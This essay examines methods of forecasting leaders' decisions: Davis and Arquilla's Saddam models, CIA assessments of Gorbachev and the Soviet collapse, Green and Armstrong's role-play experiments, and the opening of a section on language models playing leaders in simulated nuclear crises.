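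Davis gave conflicting accounts of when this work began, which affects how far it can be called a prediction. In the 2002 paper he wrote that he and Arquilla started before Iraq invaded Kuwait. In July 1990 they held a game for officials from several agencies, who spent two hours saying that any threat to Kuwait would be bluster before considering what might happen if it wasn't. Davis believed that a senior intelligence officer who took part was perhaps the first person in the crisis to conclude that Saddam would invade. But in 1997 Davis had written that the work started after the invasion, so he and Arquilla had "no trouble" constructing a model to explain it.

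The accounts are consistent if, as the 2002 paper suggests, the July game used an early sketch of the models and the full versions came later. In that case, the game deserves some credit for making officials consider an invasion, but the finished models cannot be credited with forecasting it.

Davis claimed more for the months that followed, calling the models "predictive" of Saddam's behaviour until February 1991 because Saddam did not pull out of Kuwait in the sort of compromise that American strategists feared. Davis and Arquilla were writing papers for officials during the war, so this may have been a real success. To judge it, we would need to know how much confidence they had placed in each model beforehand, because if one model predicts that Saddam will compromise and the other predicts that he will refuse, one of them will be right whatever he does.

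An analyst can combine the two models into a forecast by weighting each according to how likely it is to be right. Suppose that in July 1990 an analyst had put 80 per cent on Model 1, the best estimate, and 20 per cent on Model 2, and thought the chance of an invasion was 5 per cent under the first and 60 per cent under the second. The overall chance would have been 16 per cent, about three times the figure from Model 1 alone and perhaps enough to justify a clearer American warning. After the invasion, the analyst should have raised the weight on Model 2 to 75 per cent.

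Model 1 would have kept the other 25 per cent, and Davis would have wanted officials to continue using it. In the 2002 paper he called it a serious error to settle on one model because it looks better at the moment, since leaders change how they reason as events unfold. He thought Model 1 had dominated before the invasion because American officials and analysts had projected their own prudence onto Saddam. A second model is an easy way to guard against this mirror-imaging because it works even if analysts do not notice they are doing it.

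In *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"*, Arquilla and Davis later applied the theory to historical crises, and Davis judged the results good. This is weaker evidence than a forecast because they already knew how the crises had ended. During the Kosovo crisis of the late 1990s, British defence researchers used some of the same methods to advise their government on influencing the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, and officials reportedly found the work useful.

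Around 1995, Davis and a colleague applied the method to North Korea under its new ruler, Kim Jong Il, while the United States was developing its negotiating aims. Their audience found the analysis interesting and provocative but, to Davis's regret, unpersuasive. He did not say whether the analysis proved correct.

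## Gorbachev's cuts and the Soviet collapse, 1985-1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. Within seven years he had cut the army, Eastern Europe had left the Soviet alliance, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. People who argue over whether American intelligence predicted this usually treat three forecasts as one: that the Soviet economy was failing, that Gorbachev would cut his forces without waiting for the West to match him, and that the state would break up. An emulator tries to predict a leader's decisions, and only the cuts were a leader's decision. Gorbachev was trying to prevent the break-up.

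### The failing economy

From 1977 the CIA warned in public that Soviet growth was slowing. Stansfield Turner, then Director of Central Intelligence, told a congressional committee that year that Moscow could not keep growing by adding labour and capital. In September 1980 he testified that by the mid-1980s the economy might look so dismal that a new leadership would unite behind structural reforms. This was a good forecast of a leader like Gorbachev, made about five years before he took power. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 until March 1989, reprints both statements in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*.

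The CIA's figures were less accurate than its overall message. According to *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* (Berkowitz, 2008), the agency believed that the Soviet economy was growing by about 2 per cent a year in the early 1980s, when it was hardly growing. In 1987 the agency's *World Factbook* gave East Germany a higher output per head than West Germany, because two groups of analysts had converted the figures into dollars by different methods. In *The CIA Vindicated*, a 1995 defence of the agency's record, Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson concede that analysts who tried to distinguish 2 per cent growth from 2.5 per cent were pursuing "false precision".

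The direction of Soviet growth mattered more than its exact rate for predicting Gorbachev's problems, but the error in the rate may have affected their predicted timing. A government whose economy grows by 2 per cent a year can get by for quite a while, and in the early 1980s CIA analysts mostly expected Soviet leaders to do that. Even a joint estimate from December 1988, which judged that Gorbachev's reforms would almost certainly bring no marked improvement within five years, was too optimistic.

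### Would Gorbachev cut his forces?

In April 1986 the agencies were about to issue an estimate of future Soviet nuclear forces, and MacEachin's office worked out what those forces would cost. Even the smallest force in the draft required spending on strategic weapons to grow by 11 per cent a year, or nearly 70 per cent over five years. The Soviets had managed 10 per cent a year once, in the late 1960s, when their economy was growing more than twice as fast. MacEachin's office argued Gorbachev could not pay for this and also modernise industry, the centrepiece of his programme, unless he cut conventional forces heavily. It asked to record a dissent, but the published estimate did not include one. Some officials thought Gorbachev's reforms were only a way to buy time.

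Team B had also taken Soviet leaders at their word. MacEachin's analysts had a better way to check whether Gorbachev meant what he said about industry, because if he did, he would eventually run short of money for weapons.

In June 1988 the office published a study of the Soviet debate over how much defence was enough. Civilian specialists argued that the country did not need to match every force its rivals had. Soviet officers accepted that money was tight but objected to unilateral cuts. The CIA analysts saw "a good chance" that Gorbachev would make such cuts by the end of the decade. They thought he had strong reasons to reduce weapons purchases and construction, and perhaps the number of troops.

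This was a real forecast, with a direction and a deadline, but it didn't specify how large the change would be. The same summary included a forecast that defence spending would stay "high but flat or slowly growing", so a hurried reader could have expected very little change.

The joint estimate that followed in November was less accurate. According to Fischer's introduction to the declassified documents in *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, the agencies thought Moscow had good political, military and economic reasons to negotiate over conventional forces in Europe. They expected it to prefer mutual reductions, which would preserve the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact's numerical advantage. They thought an agreement that Moscow could accept might take years.

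On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years. He would also give up 10,000 of some 53,000 tanks and withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe.

The November estimate described fairly well what a Soviet general would want, but Gorbachev cared less about the numerical advantage and more about what it cost. The subject of the estimate may also have misled the analysts. They were writing about arms control talks, and an analyst who has to predict how Moscow will bargain may not ask whether it will make a concession without getting anything in return.

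US intelligence agencies reported "a dramatic alteration in our forecast" in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (February 1989). They judged that 25 years of growth in Soviet ground forces had ended and was highly unlikely to resume before 2000. Moscow had announced cuts of 14.2 per cent in defence spending and 19.5 per cent in arms production over two years. The agencies concluded that Gorbachev had acted to move resources to the civilian economy, since economic growth had not recovered, consumers were unhappy, and planners faced deadlines for the 1991–95 economic plan.

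CIA analysts had already pointed to the same planning deadlines in July 1987, when they predicted that Gorbachev would seek arms control agreements before Reagan left office. The agencies were right to change their forecast after the speech, but they already had most of the argument for the new forecast 17 months earlier.

Even the revised estimate was too cautious. The director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought further large unilateral cuts were less likely than his colleagues did. They all expected the Warsaw Pact to remain the world's largest concentration of military power through the 1990s. In April 1990, fourteen months later, another joint estimate described the Pact as "essentially dead".

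### Why nobody published the right number

Shortly after the UN speech, MacEachin told Congress, in unusually frank testimony quoted by Fischer, that the CIA had "never really looked" at whether forces were building that could start a political transformation in the Soviet Union. He said he would not have published such a study if it had existed, and that people would have called for him to be fired if he had. He added that "we would have been told we were crazy" if, a week before the speech, his analysts had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops.

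MacEachin's testimony needs some qualification. In June his office had predicted unilateral cuts, and he kept his job and later ran all of the CIA's analysis. But he could not have published a forecast of the size of the cut or of the political change that made it possible. He was also a little hard on his own analysts, who had written a long study of Soviet domestic stresses in April 1986, though they concluded that the regime could contain those stresses for the foreseeable future.

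The criticism he imagined would have had some merit. Nikita Khrushchev had announced a large reduction in 1960, and no Soviet leader had done anything comparable since. One case in 28 years is a base rate of less than 4 per cent a year. An analyst without a source in Gorbachev's office would have needed strong evidence to call a cut of 500,000 troops the most likely outcome.

An analyst can report an outcome without calling it likely. Suppose five agencies had put the chance of a large unilateral cut at 40, 10, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, an average of 14 per cent. If they then described only Moscow's most probable course, the president would read that Moscow preferred mutual cuts and would not learn of the 14 per cent chance of a unilateral one. The advisory board's later remedy, printing each interpretation with its odds, would have told him about that chance.

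It is hard to say how often drafting removed unlikely outcomes in this way. The rejected dissent of 1986 is the clearest documented case. By 1989 the agencies were more open about their differences. That April they put a section headed "Disagreements" in the main text of an estimate on Soviet policy towards the West. Some analysts saw Gorbachev's changes as a tactical pause, and others saw a lasting change in how Moscow defined its interests.

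Gorbachev also made his decisions hard to predict from the behaviour of Soviet institutions. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept foreign policy largely to themselves to bypass the military and the arms industry. Estimators who watched weapons purchases, deployments and exercises could therefore see nothing unusual. In December 1988, the month of the speech, a joint estimate on Soviet nuclear forces reported that the basic elements of defence policy had not changed. This was a fair account of the evidence, because a leader can reverse a policy in one speech, long before a satellite can photograph the result. The estimators knew that new ideas would take years to affect nuclear programmes.

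### The break-up

The forecasts about the survival of the Soviet system show a clear difference between the CIA's own papers and the estimates on which all the agencies agreed. These are the main ones:

| Date | Source | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Joint | For five years and the foreseeable future, social troubles will not challenge Kremlin control | The Communist Party gave up its monopoly of power in March 1990 |
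| April 1989 | CIA | Nationalist movements could tear the system apart if unchecked | The republics broke away in 1991 |
| September 1989 | CIA | Gorbachev's long-term chances of success are "doubtful at best" | He lost power in December 1991 |
| November 1989 | Joint | Turmoil will probably be manageable for the next two years | A coup attempt in August 1991 fatally weakened the state |
| November 1990 | Joint | The Soviet Union "as we have known it is finished" | The state dissolved 13 months later |
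| May 1991 | CIA | Within a year power will shift to the republics, unless a coup prevents it | The coup failed and the republics became independent |

Berkowitz and Richelson are too generous to the five-year forecast of 1985 when they point out that the period it covered ended just before the collapse. The estimators had forecast that nothing would challenge the system of political control, a stronger claim than that the state would survive. Before the five years were up, rival candidates had run in Soviet elections, the party had lost its legal monopoly, and the agencies themselves were calling the old Soviet Union finished.

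The CIA paper of April 1989 was much closer, but it looks better in hindsight than it should. It described three possible futures over five years: Gorbachev might keep control, conservatives might remove him, or radicals might take over. Almost any outcome would have fitted one of these. The September paper contained a more useful judgement, which American officials could plan on without knowing who would win. It said that, whether or not Gorbachev survived, unrest would stop Moscow from returning to the kind of military economy that had threatened the West since 1945.

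John Helgerson, the head of CIA analysis, dissented in writing from the joint estimate of November 1989, which looked ahead two years. He saw "a significant chance" that Gorbachev would "progressively lose control of events" in that time. Helgerson was right, although readers might have taken "significant" to mean anything from 25 to 60 per cent.

On 25 April 1991 George Kolt, who by then ran the Soviet office, sent officials a memorandum called "The Soviet Cauldron". He reported that leaders of the army, the interior ministry and the KGB were preparing for a broad use of force in politics. He doubted that a dictatorship would last, and thought even its short-term success "far from assured". On 17 August the CIA warned President George H. W. Bush that hardliners might act before 20 August, when Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty with the republics. The plotters acted the next day, and their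 coup soon failed.

In memoirs that Berkowitz quotes, Bush and his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, judge this warning differently. Gates believed that the CIA had given the president notice, because it had named the conditions for a coup and then reported that they were present. Bush remembered having no specific information about what might happen or when. To provide that, the CIA would have needed a source among the plotters, which even Gorbachev did not have.

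The estimators were weak on timing throughout. Fischer finds that they often foresaw an event but expected it to take longer than it did. Kolt thought that democratic forces would be dominant "before the end of this decade", but the Soviet Union was gone in eight months. They also erred in the other direction. In March 1988 the agencies said confidently that the Afghan government would not survive the Soviet withdrawal. It survived with massive Soviet aid, and in November 1989 the estimators admitted the mistake in a footnote on the first page of their next report.

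### Moynihan's charge and the CIA's defenders

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had once defended Team B, became the best-known critic of this record. He said the CIA had failed in its "single, overriding defining mission" (quoted in Berkowitz and Richelson, The National Interest). In 1995 he introduced a bill to abolish the agency.

Moynihan relied heavily on a 1991 passage in which Turner wrote that he had never heard American intelligence suggest that many Soviets recognised a growing, systemic economic problem. Berkowitz traced Moynihan's use of this passage from 1991 to 2003 and found no instance of the senator quoting an intelligence document. Turner's recollection is also hard to reconcile with his own testimony. According to MacEachin, the CIA stated at each of Turner's four annual hearings from 1977 to 1980 that Soviet leaders were aware of the problems.

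The documents therefore refute the economic part of the charge. Outside economists who reviewed the CIA's work for the House intelligence committee in 1991 criticised its comparisons of Soviet and American output. But they found it hard to believe that anyone could read the agency's annual reports and conclude that the Soviet economy was booming.

Moynihan has a better case on the break-up. Turner had argued that individual analysts' insights count for little if only the agencies' agreed view reaches the president. He overstated this, since CIA papers did reach the White House, but it is still reasonable to judge the agencies by their agreed view. In 1985 and again in November 1989, that view was that the regime would cope, and it didn't clearly change until November 1990.

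The defenders sometimes blur this difference. Berkowitz quotes the CIA's April 1989 warning and calls it "the 1989 NIE", although he attributes it in a footnote to the CIA's analysts alone. The joint estimate on Soviet stability that year instead found the turmoil manageable. MacEachin accepts that the CIA did not forecast the break-up as inevitable, "either in timing or form", but argues that it foresaw some kind of political confrontation. He was defending his own office and chose the excerpts himself, but the dated documents support this narrower claim.

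Richard Pipes, whose panel had expected Moscow to grow bolder as its power increased, wrote in 1995 that experts had been "utterly unprepared" for the Soviet collapse. Jack Matlock, who used the intelligence as American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, was less critical. In *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection of essays on its Soviet analysis, he writes that the agency missed some developments but was "right more often than not".

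In September 1989, partly because of these warnings, the White House set up a secret group to plan for Gorbachev's fall, led by Condoleezza Rice, the National Security Council's director of Soviet affairs. The National Interest article recounts that in the summer of 1990 Gates sent Bush a memorandum describing Gorbachev as a "Soviet Moses", who would lead his people to the promised land but not enter it. Bush kept supporting Gorbachev because he thought that turning to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader, would provoke a worse military crackdown. A president can have good reasons to back a foreign leader who he believes will probably fall, so Bush's policy is poor evidence about the quality of the forecasts he received.

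### What a perfect copy of Gorbachev would have predicted

Suppose the CIA had had a perfect copy of Gorbachev in late 1988, with his knowledge, beliefs and temperament. If analysts had asked it whether to cut the army unilaterally, it would have said yes and probably given the size of the cut. On this question, it would have been more accurate than any intelligence agency.

Emulating the Soviet leadership would probably also have predicted the use of force in Eastern Europe better than analysts did. In a joint estimate in May 1988, they correctly judged that Gorbachev faced greater constraints on intervening there than his predecessors had. But they still thought he would send troops in an extreme case to preserve Communist rule. When such a case arose in 1989, he didn't send them. Shevardnadze's aide Sergei Tarasenko later said that his boss had made renouncing force central to Soviet foreign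 policy from his first day as minister.

If the analysts had then asked the copy whether Eastern Europe would leave the Soviet alliance, its answer would have been no. Gorbachev seems to have believed that East Europeans would embrace his reforms and that he would therefore never have to decide whether to use force. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Gorbachev never foresaw losing the whole region within months. The May 1988 estimate did better because it listed popular upheaval and sweeping reform, both of which soon happened, among the extreme possibilities.

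Gorbachev also misjudged his own country. According to Fischer, virtually every former Soviet leader who has written about the period says Gorbachev failed to see how explosive nationalism was. Shevardnadze, a Georgian, did see it, and repeatedly warned the American secretary of state. In July 1991 Gorbachev dismissed rumours of a coup. CIA analysts knew his mind far less well than he did, but they forecast the coup better because they were watching the people he had misjudged. Kolt had warned in April that Gorbachev's appointments were making a dictatorship more likely.

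A faithful emulation of a leader reproduces the leader's mistaken beliefs. This helps an analyst predict the leader's decisions, because the leader will act on those beliefs, but it is a serious defect when predicting how the decisions will turn out. Emulation is therefore better suited to predicting whether Beijing will lift an export ban, which resembles the question about cutting the army, than whether China's chip industry will catch up with America's, which is more like the question about Eastern Europe.

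The copy would have struggled to predict even some of Gorbachev's later decisions, because they depended on events he had not expected. On 31 May 1990, at the White House, Bush asked him whether a united Germany had the right to choose its own alliance. Gorbachev unexpectedly agreed that it did, which infuriated his delegation. Valentin Falin, a senior party official, said afterwards that Gorbachev had "confided in no one". MacEachin argues that in 1985 Gorbachev could not have predicted many of the choices that shaped the collapse. Even his appointment as leader had been uncertain. Shortly before his predecessor died, the American embassy reported speculation that the Moscow party boss, Viktor Grishin, had become the leading contender.

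By 1991 much of the outcome depended on people other than Gorbachev. The coup plotters had to decide whether to act, army officers whether to obey them, and Yeltsin whether to resist. The heads of the republics had to choose between Moscow and independence. Leonid Kravchuk, the party boss in Ukraine, later said that he had decided in 1989 to leave the Union.

An analyst could have combined these uncertainties in April 1991. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance of a coup attempt within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that an attempt would fail. The Soviet Union had an 80 per cent chance of breaking up after a failed coup, 10 per cent after a successful one, and 30 per cent if nobody attempted one. The overall chance of a break-up would be 41 per cent. If the analyst then learned from a perfect emulation of Gorbachev that he would certainly hold the country together without a coup attempt,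 the chance of a break-up would still be 26 per cent, all of it from a coup attempt that Gorbachev did not expect.

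## Role-play tested against conflicts with known outcomes

Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gorbachev each made their decisions once, so nobody can rerun a forecast about them to see whether it succeeded by luck. To test forecasting methods over many attempts, Kesten Green, then a researcher in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School gave people descriptions of real conflicts, mostly under false names, and counted how often each method picked the actual outcome. People who thought hard about the parties did little better than guessing, while groups who role-played the parties interacting were right about 60 per cent of the time.

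### A water dispute, from briefing to score

Green (2005) used a 1975 dispute between Syria and Iraq as one of eight test cases in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. Syria was filling a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries moved troops to their border, and Saudi Arabia called them to a meeting.

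The briefing, printed in Green and Armstrong (2004), *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, calls Syria "Midistan", Iraq "Deltaland" and Saudi Arabia "Concordia". In about a page, it describes two months of accusations, a closed consulate, a stabbed military official and Deltaland's threat to bomb the dam. The five roles were a foreign minister and a general for each side, and a Concordian minister as mediator. The role sheet for Deltaland's foreign minister explained that his country depended heavily on the river and that he answered to a president who had taken power in a coup. It did not describe the president's temperament.

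In the role-play sessions described in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) had players read their own role and then the description. He told them to improvise but stay in character, and they could confer privately before meeting the other side. After up to about an hour, they recorded what their group had decided, or what they thought it would have decided with more time.

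The players in the water dispute had to end by stating that Midistan would release more water, that Deltaland had ordered the bombing of the dam, or that Deltaland had declared war. Syria, the real country behind Midistan, released more water, so Green counted role-plays that ended this way as correct forecasts and all others as wrong. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Nine of the ten role-play groups were right, compared with 18 of 35 students who simply judged what would happen, 4 of 8 experts on conflict and 6 of 8 game theorists.

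Repeated sessions can also produce a probability. If four out of five role-plays end in a strike, Armstrong would forecast an 80 per cent chance of one. By that rule, the forecast for the water dispute was a 90 per cent chance that Midistan would give way.

### The results by method

These are the average results. Those for role thinking cover nine conflicts and the rest cover eight.

| Method | Forecasters | Forecasts | Correct |
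|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Students | 354 | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | Experts on conflict | 106 | 32% |
| Judgement of game theorists | 23 game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Role thinking | 27 naval postgraduates | 101 | 31% |
| Role thinking | 103 students | 107 | 33% |
| Structured analogies | Experts on conflict | 97 | 46% |
| Simulated interaction | Groups of students | 105 | 62% |

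Role thinking helped neither the students nor the naval postgraduates, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts. On the same nine conflicts, simulated interaction was right 60 per cent of the time.

Few people expect this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and mediators how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50 per cent accuracy for game theorists and 40 per cent for students in a simulated interaction.

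Role-play needs more people for each forecast. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), 492 participants produced the 105 simulated forecasts, nearly five people for each. But the number of people alone does not explain role-play's advantage. The most popular answer among the role-playing groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the most popular answer among the game theorists was right in three.

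Game theorists had some reason to object to the comparison. Green wrote to 558 people, nearly all of them game theorists, and only 21 returned forecasts for his first study. Six others told him that predicting real decisions was not an appropriate use of game theory. He found no sign that the participants had built formal models, so he tested their judgement rather than game theory itself. After other researchers suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better, Green added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had written about, including the water dispute. The game theorists' accuracy improved to 39 per cent on these, compared with 63 per cent for the role-players.

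### Forecasting from similar cases

Structured analogies, a method that involves no emulation, came second. An expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how closely each resembles the new one from 0 to 10, and notes which of the possible outcomes each one suggests. The organiser then uses the closest match's outcome as the forecast. One expert who was given a disguised takeover battle rated a bank takeover 8, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3, so the bank takeover determined the forecast.

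The organiser's rule did better than the experts who supplied the analogies. In 22 instances, an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Those predictions were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time, about as often as the role-players. This figure comes from only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict. If it holds, a government that can find such experts may not need a role-play. On the water dispute, 11 of 12 forecasts from analogies were right, as were 9 of 10 from role-play.

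The structured method predicts from the outcomes of a few similar cases, like a small base rate, and it fails when there are no good precedents. The analysts who wrote the 1962 Cuba estimates relied on the precedent of the Soviet satellite states. Under the structured method, they would also have had to list how Cuba differed from those states, such as being far from Soviet protection and close to American forces.

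### Why playing might beat thinking

Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict is a chain of moves. To predict how a negotiation ends, an analyst has to predict A's offer, B's reply, A's response, and so on. If analysts are right about each step 80 per cent of the time, they have a 41 per cent chance of getting four in a row right. Role-players don't have to predict the other side's reply, because they hear it and react.

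One experiment supports him. Armstrong gave 48 pairs the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asked them to discuss the situation from the decision-makers' point of view before predicting the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles. Later results on role thinking agree, so the information on the role sheets was probably not why role-players were more accurate.

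But role-players, unlike role thinkers, take one side instead of every side, talk with colleagues, and make a decision instead of a prediction. Any of these differences could improve accuracy, even without an opponent.

A case about the drug company Upjohn suggests that role-play can predict a decision better than asking people to forecast it. The company's board had to decide what to do about Panalba, a drug that American regulators wanted off the market. Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do themselves, and 2 per cent said they would keep selling it and fight the ban. He also asked 64 people, mostly economists, to predict the company's decision, and 34 per cent chose that option. Then he had 83 groups play the board, with nobody playing the regulators, and 76 per cent of the groups decided to keep selling and fight, which is what Upjohn did.

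In a separate study, 44 people played a director who could not attend the meeting and sent in a vote. Of these, 39 per cent voted to withdraw the drug, but none of the groups that met as boards in the same study withdrew it. Sitting among other directors evidently changed what people were willing to do.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to emulate a leadership that decides in private. A Politburo would also choose whether to speed up an AI programme without Americans present. The 2 per cent figure also shows how badly mirror-imaging can fail when decent people ask what they would do in someone else's job. But Armstrong had invented some details to make the case more extreme, so the players' situation was not quite the one Upjohn faced.

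Game theorists did even better on Panalba, with 84 per cent of 19 forecasts correct. Green left the case out of his later averages, following Armstrong's argument that it involves no interaction between opposing parties. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion removed the only conflict in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players.

### How much eight conflicts can show

The advantage of simulated interaction varied a good deal between conflicts:

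| Conflict | Guessing | Students' unaided judgement | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 27% | 29% |
| American football players threaten to strike | 25% | 13% | 57% | 60% |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| A telephone company resists a takeover | 25% | 29% | 8% | 40% |
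| British Steel considers buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 38% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 36% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 92% | 90% |
| Nurses demand higher pay | 33% | 64% | 57% | 82% |

Simulated interaction beat the students' unaided judgement in all eight conflicts, by an average of 31 percentage points. If these were a random sample of conflicts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that average would run from about 17 to 45 points, and it would be very unlikely that the method had no advantage.

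The conflicts were not a random sample. Armstrong warned that researchers may pick past conflicts because the outcome was surprising, which makes ordinary judgement look worse than it is. In the first three conflicts in the table, all from his earlier work, students did worse than guessing, and role-players beat them by 44 points on average. In the five that Green added, the gap was 23 points. Surprising cases may therefore have inflated role-play's advantage, but they do not account for all of it.

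A more specific problem is that Armstrong and Green describe the football result differently. Armstrong writes that the ten role-plays "led to a strike 60 percent of the time". Green scores the same sessions as 60 per cent correct, but he counts only a long strike as correct. Of the game theorists, 88 per cent forecast a strike, but they disagreed about its length, and Green marked only 29 per cent of their forecasts correct. Armstrong may have left out the word "long". If his figure covers strikes of any length, the game theorists did better than the role-players on this case, and their average across all eight cases would rise from 31 to 38 per cent, still well below the role-players' average.

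The fixed lists made every method's task easier than a real forecaster's. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after they knew the outcome, so it always included the right answer. A CIA analyst in 1988 had no such list and would first have had to think of a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. Some options were also hard to score as simply right or wrong. In the dispute over the employee's pay grade, Green conceded that two or perhaps three of the four options were at least partly right. To check whether this mattered, he had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Role-players' choices averaged 6.6, game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1, so the ranking of the methods did not depend on strict scoring.

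Some forecasters could have recognised the cases, since the football briefing names the league, the union leader and the year. Green and Armstrong asked experts whether they knew each conflict and discarded eight responses from people who did. Recognition is unlikely to have produced the main result, because it would have helped role-players no more than it helped people who only read the briefings and judged. Armstrong also published his forecast of the football strike in a Philadelphia newspaper in July 1982, before the strike began.

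Nearly all of this evidence comes from Green, Armstrong and their colleagues. Armstrong collected many of the early role-plays. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2002), his commentary on Green's first study, he argued that biases in the design had favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger.

Other researchers have studied related questions. In 2012, Dilek Önkal and colleagues asked whether role-playing improves a group's forecasts, and in 2022, Konstantia Litsiou and colleagues compared methods for predicting the success of megaprojects. An independent replication would need new conflicts, preferably unresolved ones, chosen by people with no stake in the method. Green himself called for more tests on unresolved conflicts.

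Experiments with language models do not yet fill the gap. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated players with 214 national security experts in a US-China crisis, but the crisis was fictional, so there was no real outcome to check either group against. Green's old cases would not be a reliable test for a model either, because the briefing for "Midistan" and the article that identifies it as Syria are both public, and the model may have seen both in training.

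### From a pay dispute to a Politburo

Advocates have nevertheless recommended the method for much harder cases. Wharton Magazine applied the research to American policy on Iran and North Korea, and *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) cites Armstrong's chapter in connection with games about AI.

The water dispute is the only one of the eight that resembles these, since military rulers ran both countries. Students who knew nothing about those rulers still got the outcome right nine times out of ten, which suggests that the situation pushed most people in those roles towards a settlement, whatever their personalities. When a situation has that much influence, an emulator does not need to know the leader well.

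A student playing Khrushchev in 1962 would have needed a role sheet saying that Khrushchev expected working missiles to stop the Americans from acting. The American analysts who would have written the sheet did not think he believed that. Every group would have received the same mistaken sheet, so running the game 50 times would only have made the mistake look more certain.

Green could avoid this in some cases by asking the people involved. For the nurses' dispute, he interviewed representatives of both sides, and the nurses' chief negotiator accepted his description as fair. Forecasters can't ask the Politburo Standing Committee to correct a briefing on its motives. Its preparations may also be secret, whereas newspapers covered the quarrel between Syria and Iraq.

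The accuracy of role-play also depends on the number of participants in the conflict. Students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom the party out of power will nominate for president. By 1984 they had been right 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests for which opinion polls were also available, the students and the polls were each right eight times. Armstrong concluded that role-play had offered no advantage in a contest with so many participants. China's response to a chip rule involves many ministries and firms, so it is more like a convention than a negotiation between two foreign ministers.

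Cost is less of an obstacle. Green estimated that ten role-plays with six players each would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours for writing the description.

Getting decision-makers to believe the result can be harder. Armstrong cites an account of senior American officers who role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing at all would be better. President Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing, which failed. In New Zealand, executives of the company Contact Energy played their competitors in a newly divided electricity market. The executives ignored the results because they clashed so badly with what they believed, and a manager later admitted that the exercise had "already foretold the future". Both forecasts were right, but people tend to remember and retell the ignored warnings that came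 true.

### Tetlock's experts and the forecasting tournaments

The low scores for unaided experts fit research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In a 1999 study that Green and Armstrong cite, 20 experts forecast the outcomes of foreign-policy conflicts no better than chance. Green, in *The Ombudsman*, later compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. One response, *Comment: Experts who don't know they don't know*, called the experts' poor results unsurprising and cited Tetlock's study of hundreds of political experts, who made thousands of forecasts over many years and were often wrong. Tetlock suggested that keen readers of The New York Times should be able to do about as well.

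The experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, did less badly than those he called hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big theory. Team B reasoned like hedgehogs when it interpreted Soviet doctrine in 1976.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting tournament. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions about world events with fixed deadlines, and the organisers computed Brier scores. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They found that short training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the best performers all improved accuracy. The top 2 per cent, the "superforecasters", mostly stayed ahead in later years, which is hard to explain by luck.

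These forecasters could start from a base rate, adjust it for the case, and revise it whenever news arrived, without having to emulate anyone. Some may have imagined themselves in a leader's place, but the organisers scored only the probabilities they gave.

The percentages don't show that either approach is better. Many tournament questions ask whether something will change by a certain date, so always answering "no" can give a high hit rate, whereas guessing was right only 28 per cent of the time in Green's conflicts. A fair comparison would put the same questions, with the same deadlines, to experienced tournament forecasters and to role-playing groups. Each question might need ten role-plays, and it would take dozens of questions for a difference in Brier scores to be meaningful.

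## Language models playing national leaders in crisis games

RAND's analysts had to write every rule that Ivan and Sam followed. A language model can play a leader from a page or two of description, so researchers can now stage crises between automated leaders with little effort. These leaders respond to each other's moves, as Green's role-players did. Green scored his role-plays against what had really happened, but most of the crises that language models play are invented, so there is no real outcome to score them against.

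### How a game runs

The organiser first describes the states and their leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) loosely based two fictional nuclear powers on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated, cautious and afraid of looking weak. Premier Beta rose from humble origins and is dramatic, unpredictable and willing to take risks. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta has 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. Each side also receives an intelligence assessment of the other leader and a description of the crisis.

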